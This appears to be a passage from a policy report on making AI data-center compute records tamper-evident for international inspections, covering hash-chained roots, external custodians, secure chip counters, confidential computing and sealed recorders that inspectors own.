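A data center could also give tenants a signed receipt for each job, promising to add it to the log within a set time. Certificate Transparency logs do this when they accept a certificate, typically promising to add it within 24 hours. If a job never appeared in the log, its receipt would prove the omission. Crosby and Wallach want whoever submits an entry to pass the log's response to auditors immediately, so that the submitter can't help hide the entry later. Receipts would help much less at a company that trains its own models,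 because only its employees would hold them.

### Who holds the roots and keys

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already offers customers signed logs through CloudTrail, a service that records actions in a customer's account, such as starting a virtual machine. If the customer turns on integrity validation, CloudTrail hashes each log file and lists the hashes every hour in a digest file, which AWS signs with its private key. Each digest also includes a hash of the previous one, so the digests form a hash chain. AWS delivers a digest even when the account had no activity, so the customer can distinguish an inactive hour from a missing file.

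Signed digests protect a customer well against intruders and its own staff. They would not protect inspectors if AWS were the operator under inspection, because AWS writes the log files and holds the signing key. It could write a new history, recompute the hashes and sign every digest again. Inspectors who first saw the digests during their visit would find nothing wrong. If they had received each digest within an hour of its creation, they could compare the two versions and catch the change.

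The same applies to any operator that keeps its own roots until inspectors ask for them. A quarter's hourly roots come to 2,160 values, or about 69 kilobytes, which is small enough for the operator to send to the inspectorate, the other states in the agreement and an independent archive. Crosby and Wallach also warn that a dishonest log keeper may show different histories to different auditors. The recipients should therefore compare their roots, or the operator should publish them where everyone sees the same values.

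A custodian that answers to the operator's own government adds little assurance. States that distrust each other could hold each other's roots instead. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes a way to link the histories of services that do not trust one another, and Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that enter values from each other's chains in their own logs. If an American and a Chinese data center each logged the other's root every day, neither could alter its earlier records without contradicting a record in the other country, and neither would see the other's jobs.

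### Counters and receipts in the chip

Inspectors would have stronger evidence if the operator's software did not write the entry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would measure their own work and sign the result. Each chip would hold a private key that never left it, and inspectors could use the matching public key to confirm that a reading came from that chip.

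AI chips already count operations, memory transfers and other activity to help programmers find faults, but users can reset these counters. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that users can't reset, combined with monotonic counters, which can only go up and keep their value when the power is off. At 40% utilization, run_a would have added about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP to the counter of each of its 4,096 accelerators. If the scheduler listed those machines as idle, signed readings from before and after the run would show that the record was false. A single reading at the end of the quarter would give only the chip's total, so inspectors would want readings at least every few hours. Even frequent readings would not show whether the chip was training a model or serving one.

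A chip can't constantly save a fast-changing count to permanent memory, because saving is slow and wears out the memory. But if it saved only once an hour, an operator could keep nearly all the chip's work out of the count by cutting the power every 59 minutes and restarting. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor with enough charge to save the latest count when the power fails. Alternatively, the chip could round the count up each time it restarts.

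A chip's total FLOP does not show which training run the work belonged to. Petrie and Aarne propose a secure processor that would list every accelerator that had contributed to the data it was handling, along with the FLOP each had performed. When one accelerator sent data to another, the list would go with the data. The receiving processor would keep the higher figure for each accelerator.

A single running total would not work because it can count the same operations twice. For example, one accelerator performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The first accelerator would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, when the true total is 3,000. The processor avoids this by keeping a separate figure for each source. For a million accelerators, the list of figures would take about 30 megabytes.

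Having the count follow the model would largely solve the problem of joining hundreds of job records into one run. An operator could still try to save a partly trained model and later reload it as ordinary outside data with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne would therefore hash incoming data and require either an auditor's explanation of it or a delay, perhaps of months, before the chips could use it.

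Most chip-based records are still proposals. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one of the simpler forms, in which chips log hashes of a model's weights, was one to five years away. They think it would probably be useful even on existing chips, though ideally the chip would sign each log. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new accelerators with built-in secure processors would displace older chips in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. If work began in October 2026, that would be between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing accelerators, such as a modified network card, would be faster, but an operator could disconnect them more easily.

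Nobody has published a firm price. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would see adding 1 to 2% to a data center's cost as significant in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if it had high-level support. These are estimates of what developers would accept, and the real cost could be higher. They also calculate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would use about 3% of the chip's computing power.

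The main weakness is that the operator has the chips in its own building for years. If it extracts a chip's private key, it can sign any count it likes for that chip. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each chip in an enclosure that erases the key when someone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at an unknown cost per device. That cost matters because an operator hiding a 10^25 FLOP run over a whole quarter would have to break into about 3,200 accelerators without leaving marks that inspectors could find. Sensitive enclosures could also raise false alarms, and in a cluster of thousands of chips, even rare ones would interrupt honest work.

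### Confidential computing

Some of the necessary hardware is already on sale. Confidential computing uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or change it. The processor can also sign a statement of which program it loaded. Baker and colleagues would use TEEs to produce workload certificates, which could attest that specific code and data produced a given model, or that a given model produced a given answer. A certificate would address false labels, which a Merkle tree can't detect.

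Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were working on such records in 2025. In EQTY's design, keys inside the processor and GPU sign a record of the software the machine loads first. A temporary key signs any code or data it loads afterwards.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still rates TEEs on AI chips as needing research before governments could rely on them. It says current versions do not support work spread across several GPUs, which would rule out any large training run. That limit may be out of date, since Petrie and colleagues also described it in 2025 and added that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would remove it.

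Physical security is a more lasting concern. Cloud companies use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to assure customers that their data is private, but according to O'Gara and colleagues, the designs do not address threats from an untrusted operator. In one known attack, someone disturbs a chip's voltage just as it checks the signature on its low-level software, causing the chip to accept an altered version. Petrie and Aarne conclude that TEE-based records could be introduced fairly quickly but would probably not be secure against a sophisticated operator with unrestricted access to the machines.

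An operator could also run some of its work outside the TEE, where it would produce no certificate, so inspectors would still need compute accounting. The overhead should be modest where the chips already support TEEs, although the extra encryption can slow some AI work.

In principle, operators could avoid trusted hardware by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation took place without revealing its contents. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) looks for ways to reduce this overhead with better hardware and lists seven open problems, including how to commit to data as it crosses a network.

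### A recorder that inspectors own

Schneier and Kelsey point out that much of their method would be unnecessary if the machine had a fast, reliable and constant link to a trusted one, because it could send each entry there immediately. They also note that cryptography can only reveal a deletion. Preventing one requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Cliff Stoll, who tracked a computer intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.

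A modern version could be a sealed box at the data center with write-once storage. The operator's systems would send it a copy of every scheduler entry, health log and repair note over a one-way link, so the box could not send anything back. Assuming each job record takes a kilobyte, a quarter's records at Seren's rate would take about 15 gigabytes. The operator could encrypt the entries and release keys only for those that inspectors drew. Schneier and Kelsey's design already gives each entry its own key, so a reader can open some entries without being able to read or change the rest.

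No one appears to have built such a recorder for AI inspections, but it would need only ordinary parts. Most of the cost would come from seals, cameras, maintenance visits and the checks each side would want to make on the recorder. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, so a seal alone would not be enough. The operator could also unplug the link and blame a fault, so inspectors should treat a lost connection like any other gap in the records.

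The recorder would still get its job entries from the operator's scheduler, so, like a Merkle tree, it could preserve a false label intact. It would be more valuable if it also stored readings from the inspectors' own power meters and network recorders, because the operator does not write those.

### What an agreement could require now

Roots are of little use if the operator has deleted the records behind them, because a hash can show that an entry existed but not what it contained. An agreement should therefore start with a minimum retention period, long enough to cover the work itself, the wait for inspectors and any dispute. A training run like Salamandra's, which the team expected to take 215 days, could begin ten months before inspectors saw its last records at a quarterly inspection. Keeping records for one year would then leave very little time to resolve a dispute, while the five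 years that BIS requires from approved data centers abroad would be more than enough.

Five years of job records would take up about 300 gigabytes, so storing them is not an obstacle. Scripts, settings and training logs are usually small too. Checkpoints are large, but once the operator had committed to them, it could delete those that inspectors did not draw, as in SciCheck. If the operator is to replace employees' names with codes, it has to do so before it builds the tree.

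| Measure | What it would secure | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention period | Records still exist when inspectors arrive | Available at once | Does not prevent editing | Small, except for checkpoints |
| Hourly or daily roots | Records stay as the operator first wrote them | Available after minor software work | False or missing entries | 32 bytes per root |
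| Roots held by outsiders | The operator can't replace old roots | Available at once | The custodian may not be independent | Negligible |
| Inspectors' recorder | A full copy that the operator can't erase | Ordinary parts, but no known system | The operator's software supplies the job entries | Mostly seals and visits |
| Confidential computing | Which code and data produced a result | On sale, but not designed to resist the operator | Physical attacks, and work outside the TEE | Some loss of speed |
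| Signed counters and receipts | How much work each chip did, and for which model | Proposals, and years away for built-in hardware | Stolen keys, and older chips without the feature | Unknown |

The measures in the first three rows would not expose an operator that lied from the start, but they are cheap enough that states have little reason to wait for better hardware before requiring them. Delay also makes them less useful, because a root protects records only after the operator sends it. If an agreement took effect in January and the first root arrived in April, the operator would have had up to three months to rewrite the first quarter's records.
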